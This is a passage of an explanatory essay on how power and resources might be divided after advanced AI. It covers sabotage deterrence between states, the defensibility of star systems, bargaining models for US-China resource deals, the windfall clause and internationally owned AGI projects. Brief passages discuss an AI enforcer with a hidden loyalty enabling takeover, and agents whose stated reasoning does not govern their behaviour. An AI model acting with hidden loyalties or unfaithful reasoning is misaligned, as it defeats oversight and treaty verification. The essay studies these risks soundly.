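Nuclear threats also protect only what a state would plausibly risk destruction for. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A threat of nuclear war over a distant galaxy would be even harder to believe. Nuclear-armed states might therefore keep their independence on Earth while one country took nearly everything else. That could be enough for people with satiable values, but a minority with linear values would lose almost everything it cared about.

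### Threatening a rival's AI projects

A state might act before it finds out whether its nuclear weapons would still work against a superintelligent opponent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will disable a rival's AI project if they see it as a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The expectation of such attacks could perhaps deter states from making a bid for dominance.

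Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such attacks are feasible because AI projects are exposed. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps, using the example of an American lead. First, China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. Second, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives the first step a probability of about 70 per cent and each of the others about 60 per cent, assuming the earlier steps have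 happened, so the probability of all three is about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, but they show how three steps can each be likely while the full sequence is unlikely.

Each side would need to know what the other was building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies who count chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors. Spies could also raise a false alarm, for example if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistook this for a race to superintelligence.

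False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one project in 100 is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency identifies 90 per cent of such bids but also flags 5 per cent of harmless projects. About 85 per cent of its alarms would be false. A state that knew its rival might attack over a false alarm would have a reason to strike first.

Even with good information, states might disagree about what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. The main red line Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is AI research done entirely by AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. It prefers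 an earlier limit that is easier to monitor, such as one on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They add that red lines don't need to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But both sides would notice a national blackout, while an AI project could cross a vague line unnoticed inside a guarded building, which weakens the comparison.

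The threat of sabotage might also be too weak to deter a government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a government, and a project costing 5 will achieve it unless sabotaged. If sabotage works nine times in ten, going ahead is still worth 5 on average (a tenth of 100, minus 5), while halting is worth nothing. Sabotage alone deters this government only if it works more than 95 per cent of the time.

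MIRI doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Developers can also recover from sabotage by restoring an earlier copy of a model or moving to another data centre. A stronger threat would have to include punishment beyond the project, which would again risk a wider war. The United States could also deter the saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney note that its 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack.

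Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these dangers come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They also think sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it slows the rival, forces it to spend money on protection and shows how seriously others take the threat. They want MAIM to last only some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing. This makes it more a way to buy time than a lasting way to divide power. It would also give a say mainly to the few governments capable of sabotage.

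MAIM works best if AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney suggests that its supporters might want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might oppose the strongest cybersecurity. RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to prevent conflict by making the US AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state that expects to withstand a rival's lead has less reason to start a war over it. But stronger protection could hide a bid for dominance and make it harder to stop.

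### Whether star systems are easy to hold

Distance could give defenders in space an advantage that countries on Earth lack. Suppose an attacker sends a trillion-tonne fleet at half the speed of light to a star four light years away. Accelerating the fleet takes at least ten hours of the total output of a star like the Sun, not counting the fuel needed to slow down. Light from the launch reaches the defenders after four years, and the fleet arrives four years later. In those last four years, their own star gives them about 3,500 times as much energy as the launch used. They can also use all the matter in their system, while the attacker has to bring everything or build it under fire.

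The expansion of the universe would protect more distant owners, because it carries far-off galaxies away from one another until no ship could travel between them.

But attackers may have advantages too. Forethought notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. For star systems to stay secure for ever, defenders would need to keep their advantage until there were no important weapons left to invent.

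Destroying a settlement may also be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram projectile travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT. If it came from ten light years away, the light from its launch would reach the defenders only 37 days before impact. Defenders could spread out into many small habitats, but planets and large structures can't dodge. If both sides could launch such projectiles, they would be mutually vulnerable, much like nuclear powers. If only one side could, it could demand payment from the other without capturing its settlements.

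A large empire could overwhelm a small neighbour even if attacking were very inefficient. Suppose capturing one well-defended system uses up as many resources as 1,000 systems produce. An empire of a million systems could do it with 0.1 per cent of its resources. The empire would lose far more than it gained, so a ruler who only wanted wealth would not attack, but one who hated the neighbour's way of life might do so anyway.

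Forethought imagines settling space with small spacecraft carrying an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. An attacker who could forge those instructions might capture the settlement from light years away, without sending a fleet.

On balance, star systems look easier to defend than countries, especially once settlers have had time to build. But this security would protect bad rulers as well as good ones. An owner who created suffering minds would have little to fear from outsiders, and nobody could easily make distant owners keep their contracts or pay taxes for shared goods. The best chance to impose rules on these owners might be before launch, by building the rules into the AI that each spacecraft carries.

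### Why the first division would last

Under complete defence-dominance, nobody can take anyone else's star systems, so each side keeps what it has when talks fail. In the earlier example of 100 star systems, a minority with 10 would keep them all, however weak it later became, whereas without defence-dominance it could lose them to a stronger majority. If both sides had linear values and no use of the systems served both, neither could gain from trade, and the division would stay at 90 and 10 for ever. Defence-dominance therefore protects people who hold the correct values when the systems are divided, but not those who discover them later.

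The first division of space could come early, because reaching other galaxies may take little energy. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimate in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch spacecraft to all the galaxies within reach. That is roughly as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in a million years, so a power that had captured most of the Sun's output would have an enormous advantage in claiming all those galaxies at once.

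A smaller power could still launch a few spacecraft. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least as much energy as the world now uses in about 12 minutes. Launching first would not guarantee arriving first, because a follower that waited for better engines could overtake an early leader. If the universe were not expanding, a craft travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light years away some ten million years before one travelling at 98 per cent. But once everyone had the best possible engines, a one-year head start could decide who arrived first.

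### Who would own the galaxies

The rule for dividing the galaxies would determine who had something to trade. The table shows what people with the correct values would have before any trade, assuming they number 8,000 out of 8 billion and there are 20 billion galaxies.

| Rule | Who would hold power | What the minority would start with |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever controls the first successful spacecraft | Nothing, unless one of its members is in that group |
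| Auction, with everyone bidding all they have | The richest people at the time | 20,000 galaxies if its members have average wealth |
| Equal shares | Everyone alive at the time | 20,000 galaxies |

Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that whichever country or company first grabs resources in space will keep them, and that this could waste almost all of the future's potential value. If 100 people chosen at random controlled the first spacecraft, there would be a one-in-10,000 chance that any of them held the correct values. The minority with those values would still get 20,000 galaxies on average, as with a random dictator, but in nearly every case they would get nothing.

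An auction would favour people who were rich at the time. If the richest 1 per cent owned 99 per cent of all wealth and everyone in the minority belonged to the other 99 per cent, the minority could buy only about 200 galaxies. But people with satiable values might hardly bid. If only a tenth of all wealth competed for galaxies, prices would fall, and a minority with average wealth could buy 200,000.

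It also matters who receives the money from an auction. If everyone got an equal share, people who did not want galaxies could spend theirs on other things, while the minority who did want them could buy more. This would be much fairer to poor people than giving the proceeds to a single government.

Equal shares would give each person 2.5 galaxies. This is the best of the three rules for people who have not yet worked out what they value, because they would still own something when they did. But many might sell early and regret it. A ban on early sales would protect them, though it would also delay value trade.

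Forethought asks who should count as a person under such a rule. If digital people also received shares, and there were 99 of them for every human, the 8,000 people in the example would get only 200 galaxies. The correct values might still do well if some digital people held them, but whoever designed the digital people could give them all the same wrong values. Forethought also asks how much should remain under collective control. If a majority decided everything by vote, it could leave the minority with nothing to trade, even if everyone formally owned the galaxies together.

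### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by use, occupation or any other means. On its face, this rules out a national claim to a star system. The treaty also leaves every country free to explore and use space, makes governments responsible for what their companies do there, and bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

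The Outer Space Treaty does not say how to divide resources in space, and Forethought notes that it leaves unclear which private uses are legal. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies. A country that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could argue that it had claimed no territory and owned only the collectors, even if little sunlight remained for anyone else.

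The treaty also has no enforcement agency, and any country can leave it with a year's notice, so it would hardly slow down a country with a decisive lead. Forethought suggests that new space laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone can travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Lawmakers might accept such a clause now because they think the issue is remote. Once they realise that large-scale settlement is coming, Forethought expects them to have perhaps only a few years before it begins.

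## Agreements between great powers to share resources before anyone wins

The leading powers could agree to divide future resources while each still fears that the other will take everything. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that such a deal would benefit both sides, but only if they make it before they know who would win without it. The deal would work like insurance, with each side giving up part of what it could win in return for protection against losing everything.

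### What each side would accept

In the essay's model, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both sides agree that the United States has a chance p of winning, so China's chance is 1 − p.

Forethought assumes that both countries have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If the utility of r units is log₁₀(r), winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The expected utility of the race is therefore 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China.

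A side's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that it values as much as the race. This is 10^(4p) units for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China, since the logarithms of these amounts are 4p and 4(1 − p). The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its certainty equivalent:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units, so each would prefer any guarantee above 100 units to the race, even though it would get about 5,000 units on average by racing. After setting aside 100 units for each side, they have a surplus of 9,800 units to divide. The surplus shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win.

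| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An equal split gives each side 5,000 units, which is worth about 3.7. If p is the United States' chance of winning a race, racing is worth 4p to it, so it prefers the split when p is below about 0.92. China prefers the split when p is above about 0.08. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the favourite will insist on more than half. If the United States has a 99 per cent chance of winning, China could get at most 880 units.

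### Why an early deal is worth more

The odds will change as the two sides learn more, but neither side can predict the direction. If the evidence suggested that the American chance of winning would rise, both sides would already have raised their estimate. Today's estimate therefore equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

The surplus is a concave function of the odds, so a step towards certainty reduces it by more than an equal step the other way increases it. Suppose America's chance of winning is 90 per cent, and tomorrow's news will move it to 81 or 99 per cent with equal probability. The surplus would then be 8,256 or 879 units, an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today. The same is true from any starting point, so both sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they learn more.

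The favourite may still want to wait. Suppose the two sides always split the surplus equally. At 90 per cent, a deal today gives the United States 6,989 units and China 3,011. If they wait for the news, the United States will get either 5,866 or 9,560, which it values as much as a guaranteed 7,488. China will get either 4,134 or 440, which it values as much as a guaranteed 1,350. The United States would therefore rather wait, while China would rather sign. But if China offers the United States 7,500 units today and keeps 2,500, both do better by signing than by waiting. Forethought concludes more generally that the weaker side can always offer the stronger side enough to persuade it not to wait.

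### When the gain shrinks or disappears

These results depend heavily on logarithmic utility. The calculations below use the model's numbers but do not come from the essay.

If both sides have linear utility, the race is worth 10,000p + (1 − p) units to the United States and 10,000(1 − p) + p to China. These add up to 10,001 whatever the odds, because the loser keeps one unit. A deal has only 10,000 units to divide, so it can't satisfy both sides. A deal can benefit both sides if racing destroys enough of the prize. For example, if a race destroys a tenth of the winner's prize, the least the two sides would accept adds up to 9,001, which leaves a surplus of 999. But this surplus is the same at any odds, so learning more about the odds does not reduce it, and the argument for signing early is much weaker.

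A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich therefore has much more to gain from a deal than one that wants as many galaxies as possible. If only one side has linear utility, the two can still agree, but on unequal terms. At even odds, a United States with linear utility would insist on just over 5,000 units, while a China with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 100.

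The surplus also depends on how bad losing would be. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep its present 10 units, the surplus at even odds falls only from 9,800 to 9,368. When one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus falls from 6,016 to 4,968, and that side will no longer accept an equal split.

Real governments may also disagree about the odds. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes how Russian leaders in 1904 believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and revealing its plans would have made it harder for Japan to win. An AI project has a similar problem, because proving that it has made a breakthrough may help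 its rival copy the breakthrough.

With logarithmic utility, two sides can be very overconfident and still reach a deal. If each thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each insists on at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, which leaves 2,038 to divide. At 95 per cent each, they want more than 12,000 units between them and cannot agree. With linear utility and a race that destroys a tenth of the prize, they cannot agree once each puts its chance of winning above about 56 per cent.

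Leaders' interests may also differ from those of their countries. Fearon notes that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, and thinks this matters a great deal in practice. Suppose each leader expects a comfortable life even after defeat, so that losing is like having 1,000 units instead of 1. The surplus at even odds then falls from 9,800 to 3,675. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that a country may fight because factions at home cannot trust one another to share the benefits of peace. A general or company director who would lose influence under a deal might prefer the race, even if the country as a whole would not.

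### What two survivors would add to value trade

Forethought argues that even two separate systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. How much a deal to share resources helps the correct values depends on who holds power inside each country. Suppose one person in a million holds those values. One of the powers is a democracy whose 200 million citizens all have real influence, and ten people rule the other. If each power is equally likely to win a race, there is about a 50 per cent chance that anyone with the correct values will have power. A deal makes this almost certain. If ten people rule each country, a deal only raises the chance from about 10 in a million to 20 in a million.

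Most of the gain goes to satiable values, as it does with any wider spread of power. A deal could also provide moral public goods. If each side had an even chance of winning the race, each could keep 2,500 units, and together they could put the remaining 5,000 into something both value. Both would still be far better off than if they raced.

Other countries have no part in the model. Two governments could sign an agreement that suited them both and left everyone else with nothing.

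### Why the winner might break its promise

Suppose the two powers agree on equal shares, and the United States then gains a decisive strategic advantage. It could keep its 5,000 units or take all 10,000. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the essay, objects that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

Logarithmic utility reduces the temptation to break the deal. Keeping half is worth 3.7, and taking everything is worth 4. If breaking the deal carried an 8 per cent risk of falling back to 1 unit, it would be worth only 3.68, so the United States would keep its word. With linear utility, the risk would have to be about 50 per cent to deter it. Enforcement could therefore work without being certain to punish a breach, but a power with a decisive strategic advantage may face almost no risk.

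The weaker side can see this in advance, which may lead to war before anyone has broken a promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some bargain to fighting, but one will later have a reason to abandon it. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia was growing too strong. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion.

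Powell shows how large a shift in power must be to cause such a war. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning a war will increase by D. If both sides are patient and indifferent to risk, the declining side prefers to fight now when

D(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a shift in power causes war only if it raises the rising side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent would not cause a war, but a rise from 40 to 70 per cent would. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to cause one.

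An intelligence explosion could make D very large within months, and space could make d very small. If the two sides cared only about the Earth, a war that ruined half the world's economy would destroy half of what was at stake. But it would leave distant galaxies untouched, so a government with linear values might see the damage as minor, provided somebody survived to claim those galaxies.

The historical evidence is mixed on how common this danger is. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, reply to theories that explain war this way that large and rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare. Their reply is less reassuring if AI makes such shifts common. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the race for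 superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before either side succeeds.

### Growing in step

The two powers could try to prevent a large shift in power by growing at matching rates. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate, so each would lose more from cheating than it gained. According to Forethought, this requires that each side can observe the other, that no single breach is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections to verify compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both sides remained vulnerable to retaliation.

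*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives theoretical support to this approach. In most models of war, states bargain over territory or wealth, but their military strength is fixed. Chadefaux lets them bargain over their strength too, and finds that shifts in power then never cause war if both sides have full information and can freely trade away weapons and other sources of strength.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of Chadefaux's examples. The US navy was on course to overtake Britain's, and relations between the two countries had become tense. Under the treaty, the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The limits held for about 14 years, until Japan withdrew. Like battleships, chips and data centres are expensive and hard to hide, so governments could limit them in a similar way.

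Better algorithms are much harder to count or give up. Chadefaux finds that bargaining over power can fail when strength arrives in one large jump, as with a country's first nuclear weapon, or when the source of strength is also valuable for other reasons. China, for instance, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. AI has both problems, since one discovery could put a project far ahead, and a system that finds new medicines could also help design weapons.

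Repeated dealings do not deter a decisive breach, because the victim cannot retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunfighters would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Matching a rival's growth is therefore most useful early on, while neither power could win with a single surprise move.

An armed balance also costs money. Powell shows that states may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the model with linear utility, where a race destroys a tenth of the prize, the two powers would prefer to race if the balance took more than about a tenth of all resources. With logarithmic utility, they could spend 90 per cent and still prefer the balance.

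### Agreeing in stages

A first agreement could cover only the resources that people are likely to use within, say, 20 years. Both sides would risk less by signing, and they could negotiate over the rest when they knew more. But whoever had become stronger by then could demand better terms. If the American chance of winning had reached 99 per cent, China's share would fall from 5,000 units to at most 880. Both sides would know this from the start, so they might spend the 20 years racing to become stronger.

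Short agreements work well for resources that neither side can use to dominate the other. They work poorly for the Sun's energy, because whoever collected most of it during the first agreement could dictate the terms of the next.

### AI that binds its owners

Governments could also give up some of their freedom to break a deal. Forethought suggests that each side could put AI in charge of retaliation, with instructions to respond proportionately to small breaches. Each could also build a system that would damage its own country's assets if its government broke the agreement.

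Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose a milder version, in which AI agents would follow a government's instructions but refuse to violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would use computing time to consider whether the treaty allowed the action. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this proposal, which assumes that an AI can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse an illegal act. If an agent's stated reasoning does not control its behaviour, that reasoning gives the other side little evidence that the agent will comply with the treaty.

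Inspection is difficult even if the technology works. China would have to check that the United States was running the AI it had shown to inspectors. It would also have to check that no other system could do the same work without the restriction, because an army that follows the treaty offers little protection if the United States has a second, secret army that doesn't.

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that it could enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way to change course in a crisis. In the resource-sharing model, for example, each side would accept anything above 100 units at even odds. If the United States first builds an AI that will race unless it gets 9,000, China does better to accept 1,000 than to refuse. If both build such systems before learning of the other's, they are committed to a race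 that neither wanted.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that people must stay involved in major military decisions, though neither government explained how this would work. Such a rule would lower the risk of accidental retaliation. It would also rule out AI that would make threats credible by punishing a breach of an agreement even when its government no longer wants to.

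### A joint enforcer or merged institutions

The two powers could instead build a military force that belonged to neither. Jointly designed AI would control it and use it only to enforce the agreement and keep order. In the past, any force strong enough to do this would have been worth capturing, and its human commanders might have had loyalties of their own. Forethought hopes that AI commanders could be tamper-proof and easy for both sides to check.

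A shared enforcer is the only proposal that could still work after one country had become much stronger than the other, provided the enforcer was stronger than both. It would also be a singleton, and a hidden loyalty or a later takeover could give one group control of everything. The two powers would need some other way to keep the peace while they built it. They could transfer weapons to it in small, equal steps, so that neither was ever at the other's mercy.

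Merging institutions is more gradual. France, West Germany and four other countries created the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and put two industries essential for war under a common authority. Chadefaux points out that the authority could impose fines but had no physical means of enforcing them. Its monitoring was still useful, because it would have given neighbours early warning if a country secretly diverted steel to weapons. Joint AI projects would apply the same idea to computing.

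The Community's success is weak evidence that a merger between the United States and China would work. Its members shared an enemy in the Soviet Union and had American troops on their territory, and West Germany had recently lost a war. Merging the security institutions of two rivals would also require each to reveal secrets that the other could use if the project failed.

Forethought is fairly unsure that any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because governments could combine them. For example, matched limits on chips could keep the odds close to even while the two sides built a stronger mechanism. Talks between the U.S. and China are still far from an agreement to share the solar system. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to discuss superintelligence,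 with a first meeting due by November.

### Early deals between individuals

Private deals are easier to enforce because courts can uphold them, and they could help people with linear values. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will split either 200 or 20 units of resources equally, and the two totals are equally likely. Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob promises Annie 30 units if there are 200, and Annie promises Bob 8 if there are 20. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66. Bob accepts a lower average in return for less risk, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. If many people made such deals, those with linear values would control a larger share of a rich future.

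Two parties could also make a deal that depends on how an AI they both trust answers a moral question. Someone who would care far more about resources if a particular moral view proved correct could give up resources in all other cases in exchange for more in that one. If the view had a 10 per cent chance of being correct, this could multiply their resources in that case by at most about ten, however much they cared. Two equally rich powers trading with each other could at most double their resources in the cases they cared about more.

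Whether courts would enforce such deals depends on how people acquire property in space. If governments auction star systems, people can stake money they already have. If every citizen receives a free share, a deal made beforehand would have to cover future income, but common-law courts generally do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not exist yet.

### Deciding before people are wise enough

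The strongest reason to delay is that people might later realise they had reasoned badly. Someone might sell a claim to a galaxy because they cannot imagine wanting it, then discover after much reflection that they could have used it for something they care about deeply. If AI has taken over most work by then, they could not earn the money to buy it back.

A Forethought essay gives Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government distributed vouchers equally to all citizens, each representing a share of national wealth. According to the essay, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. This account is too simple, because many Russians put their vouchers into investment funds that later failed, and some of the largest fortunes came from a separate 1995 scheme in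 which banks acquired stakes in major companies by lending to the government. But the vouchers show that an equal distribution can fail to spread power for long if people cannot tell what their shares are worth.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 suggests that governments can agree early without settling everything. The governments did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be, and the treaty allowed for a review after 30 years. Forethought thinks this may have made agreement possible. The treaty also set aside the members' territorial claims instead of deciding who was right. When the 30 years ended in 1991, the members kept the treaty and signed a ban on mining. They could wait because Antarctic minerals were expensive to extract and nobody could use them to dominate the world. The Sun's energy probably won't be as expensive to capture, and a country could probably use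 it to dominate the others.

The Russian case counts more against letting individuals sell their claims than against a deal between governments. Refusing to sign is also an early choice, because the race may give everything to one power before anyone has become wiser. An agreement that divides resources but leaves their use open preserves more options than refusing does. It becomes riskier if it also decides what people may do with their share, or if it permanently excludes everyone too weak to take part.

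Safeguards could reduce the harm from bad private deals. People might have to show that they understood what they were giving up, and courts could cancel deals that were clearly foolish when the parties made them. A simpler rule would stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their future claims. Cancelling a deal is more dangerous between great powers. Unless they have built a joint enforcer, no court has authority over them, and the stronger side could declare the agreement a mistake as soon as it no longer needed it.

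## Proposals to share or restrain the projects that build advanced AI

A deal to divide future resources may collapse once one side gains a lead in AI. Governments and companies could reduce that danger by sharing AI projects so that nobody holds the lead alone. A company could promise to give away part of its profits or sell shares worldwide, and several governments could jointly own one project. Governments could also agree not to build superintelligence for now.

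These arrangements variously share profits, votes and the power to stop a project. A right to a tenth of a project's profits makes its holder rich for as long as the project pays, but doesn't by itself give them bargaining power. Someone who can stop the project from acting can ask for something in return for letting it proceed. A vote may not give its holder that power. If one member has 52 per cent of the votes and a simple majority decides, the members with the other 48 per cent cannot change any result. Income can still turn into power if people use it to buy chips, land or galaxies, and if somebody protects what they have bought.

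### Promising away the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to donating part of those profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It would owe 1 per cent of the profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that.

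"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that signs the clause and earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits. Signing today would be cheap because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning them, the expected cost is about $650 million in present value, roughly one and a half times what the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

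Under the clause, the company's owners would keep all their votes. Even if its profits reached half of world output, the company would donate only about 44 per cent of them and would keep control of all its assets. If the payments stopped, the recipients could sue, but this would help only while courts could force the company to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company might find loopholes or simply break its promise, and that the clause probably cannot prevent this by itself. They also accept that taxation might be better overall. The clause's advantages are that it needs the consent of only a few companies and can send money abroad.

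As designed, the clause creates hardly any new power-holders. It could create some if companies gave recipients capital they could keep and invest, instead of annual payments.

Later work has developed the windfall clause, but the clause would still share wealth without sharing control. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which companies that sign the clause gain less from winning, so they have less reason to cut corners on safety. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as a goal in its own right and the clause as a voluntary way to pursue it. No leading developer has publicly signed one. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in 2019, capping its investors' returns and reserving the rest for its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their stakes, which would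 also share wealth without sharing control.

### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests opening the leading AI companies to investors everywhere, including citizens and governments of rival countries. Any one country's holdings might be capped at, say, 20 per cent. Host governments would still regulate the companies, but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes.

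Shareholders would receive profits, but some could have far more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class, and founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If those made up 1 per cent of all shares, and the public held the rest with one vote each, the founders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the model permits founders to have this much control.

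Bostrom argues that even unequal shareholding would be fairer than an American government project. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, all had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. These figures compare the sizes of people's stakes, which are a poor guide to bargaining power because a million small shareholders may be unable to block anything.

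The strongest member is the host government, which could seize the company once it became valuable enough. Wide ownership would give influential people at home and abroad a reason to oppose a seizure. The company could also place data centres in several countries and give foreign governments a joint off switch. For example, if nine countries each held a key and the data centres ran only while at least four of them kept sending a signal, any six could shut the data centres down by staying silent, but no fewer could.

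In replies to comments on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom describes a "dual veto", in which a plan would need the approval of both the company and its host government. Power would therefore be divided between those two, plus any group of countries with enough keys. One commenter objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who, in the commenter's view, had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, but there should be a presumption against confiscating money people had invested under the existing rules.

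Bostrom also considers whether shares would matter if AI brought astronomical wealth. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. This would be plenty for people with satiable values but almost nothing for people with linear values, and both groups would depend on the owner's generosity.

### A project owned by several governments

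The United States could have built a global satellite network alone, but it chose to share this strategic technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to run the network. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and goodwill in developing countries, which imposing an American system would have undermined. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent within five years.

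Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. They would contract the work out to one or more companies and ban the largest training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them.

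| | Intelsat under the 1964 agreement | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5%, or plus 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two thirds of votes, and two thirds of founders |
| Income | Returns on members' investments | Profits in proportion to equity, with 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing |
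| When the terms expire | Talks on new terms began in 1969 | Five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |

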